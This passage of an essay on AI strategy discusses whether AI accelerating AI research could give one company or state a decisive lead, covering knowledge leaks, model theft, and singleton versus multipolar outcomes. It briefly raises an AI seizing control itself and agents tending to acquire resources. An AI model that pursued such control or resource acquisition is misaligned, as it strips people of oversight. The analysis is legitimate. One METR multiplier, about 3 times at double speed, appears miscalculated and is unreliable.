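Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow is convincing for hospitals, courts and shops, but much less so for AI companies. A developer can use its own model on the day it finishes training, with no customer to persuade and few regulations to satisfy. AI could therefore keep improving AI inside one company for a long time before the rest of the economy changed much. Their best reply is that the company would still need other people's chips, electricity and permission to turn its research into power.

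### When a lead becomes decisive

Acceleration can make a lead more valuable even if the rival speeds up just as much. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both double their speed. The rival still reaches each milestone six months later, but those six months now hold a year of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old speed, they would hold five years of progress. METR's time horizons used to double about every seven months, so the leader's horizon would be about 3 times as long as its rival's at double speed and nearly 400 times as long at ten times the speed.

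If only the leader doubled its speed, the gap would also grow in months. After a year, its rival would need 18 months to reach where the leader already was. This situation most favours a single winner. METR's assessment covers one company, so it can't show whether this is happening. If Google's pace really hasn't changed, Anthropic could be pulling away from Google on this measure. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models is consistent with that but could have other causes.

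However, knowledge leaks, which helps followers more than the leader. Researchers change jobs, rivals copy published ideas, and new products show what is possible. Lifland and colleagues think that if developers train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft could erase a lead of several months in a day if the thief had enough computing power to use what it stole.

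A large lead in research would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires an effective response to every move an opponent could make. The leader would still depend on chip factories that take years to build, and its government could seize its computers or order it to stop. States with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them. The leader might eventually overcome all these obstacles, but its rivals would have a strong reason to act before it did.

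The winner might be a company or a state rather than an AI. As long as people choose the research goals and can revoke the AI's access, any dominance belongs to them. The result would be a singleton in Takahashi's sense only if the AI itself gained control, either because people handed decisions over to it or because it took control of them. Takahashi suggests that whether a multipolar world or a singleton emerges may depend on whether designers can limit an agent's tendency to acquire resources.

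Faster research makes the ecosystem scenario somewhat less secure, because it requires agents to stop improving before any could dominate. But faster research doesn't make one winner the likely result, since several companies could accelerate together and governments could agree on limits. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would be a deliberate attempt to reach something like the multipolar scenario. Such an agreement would be easier to reach while the leading developers were still close in capability, since a country that expected to win would have little reason to sign.
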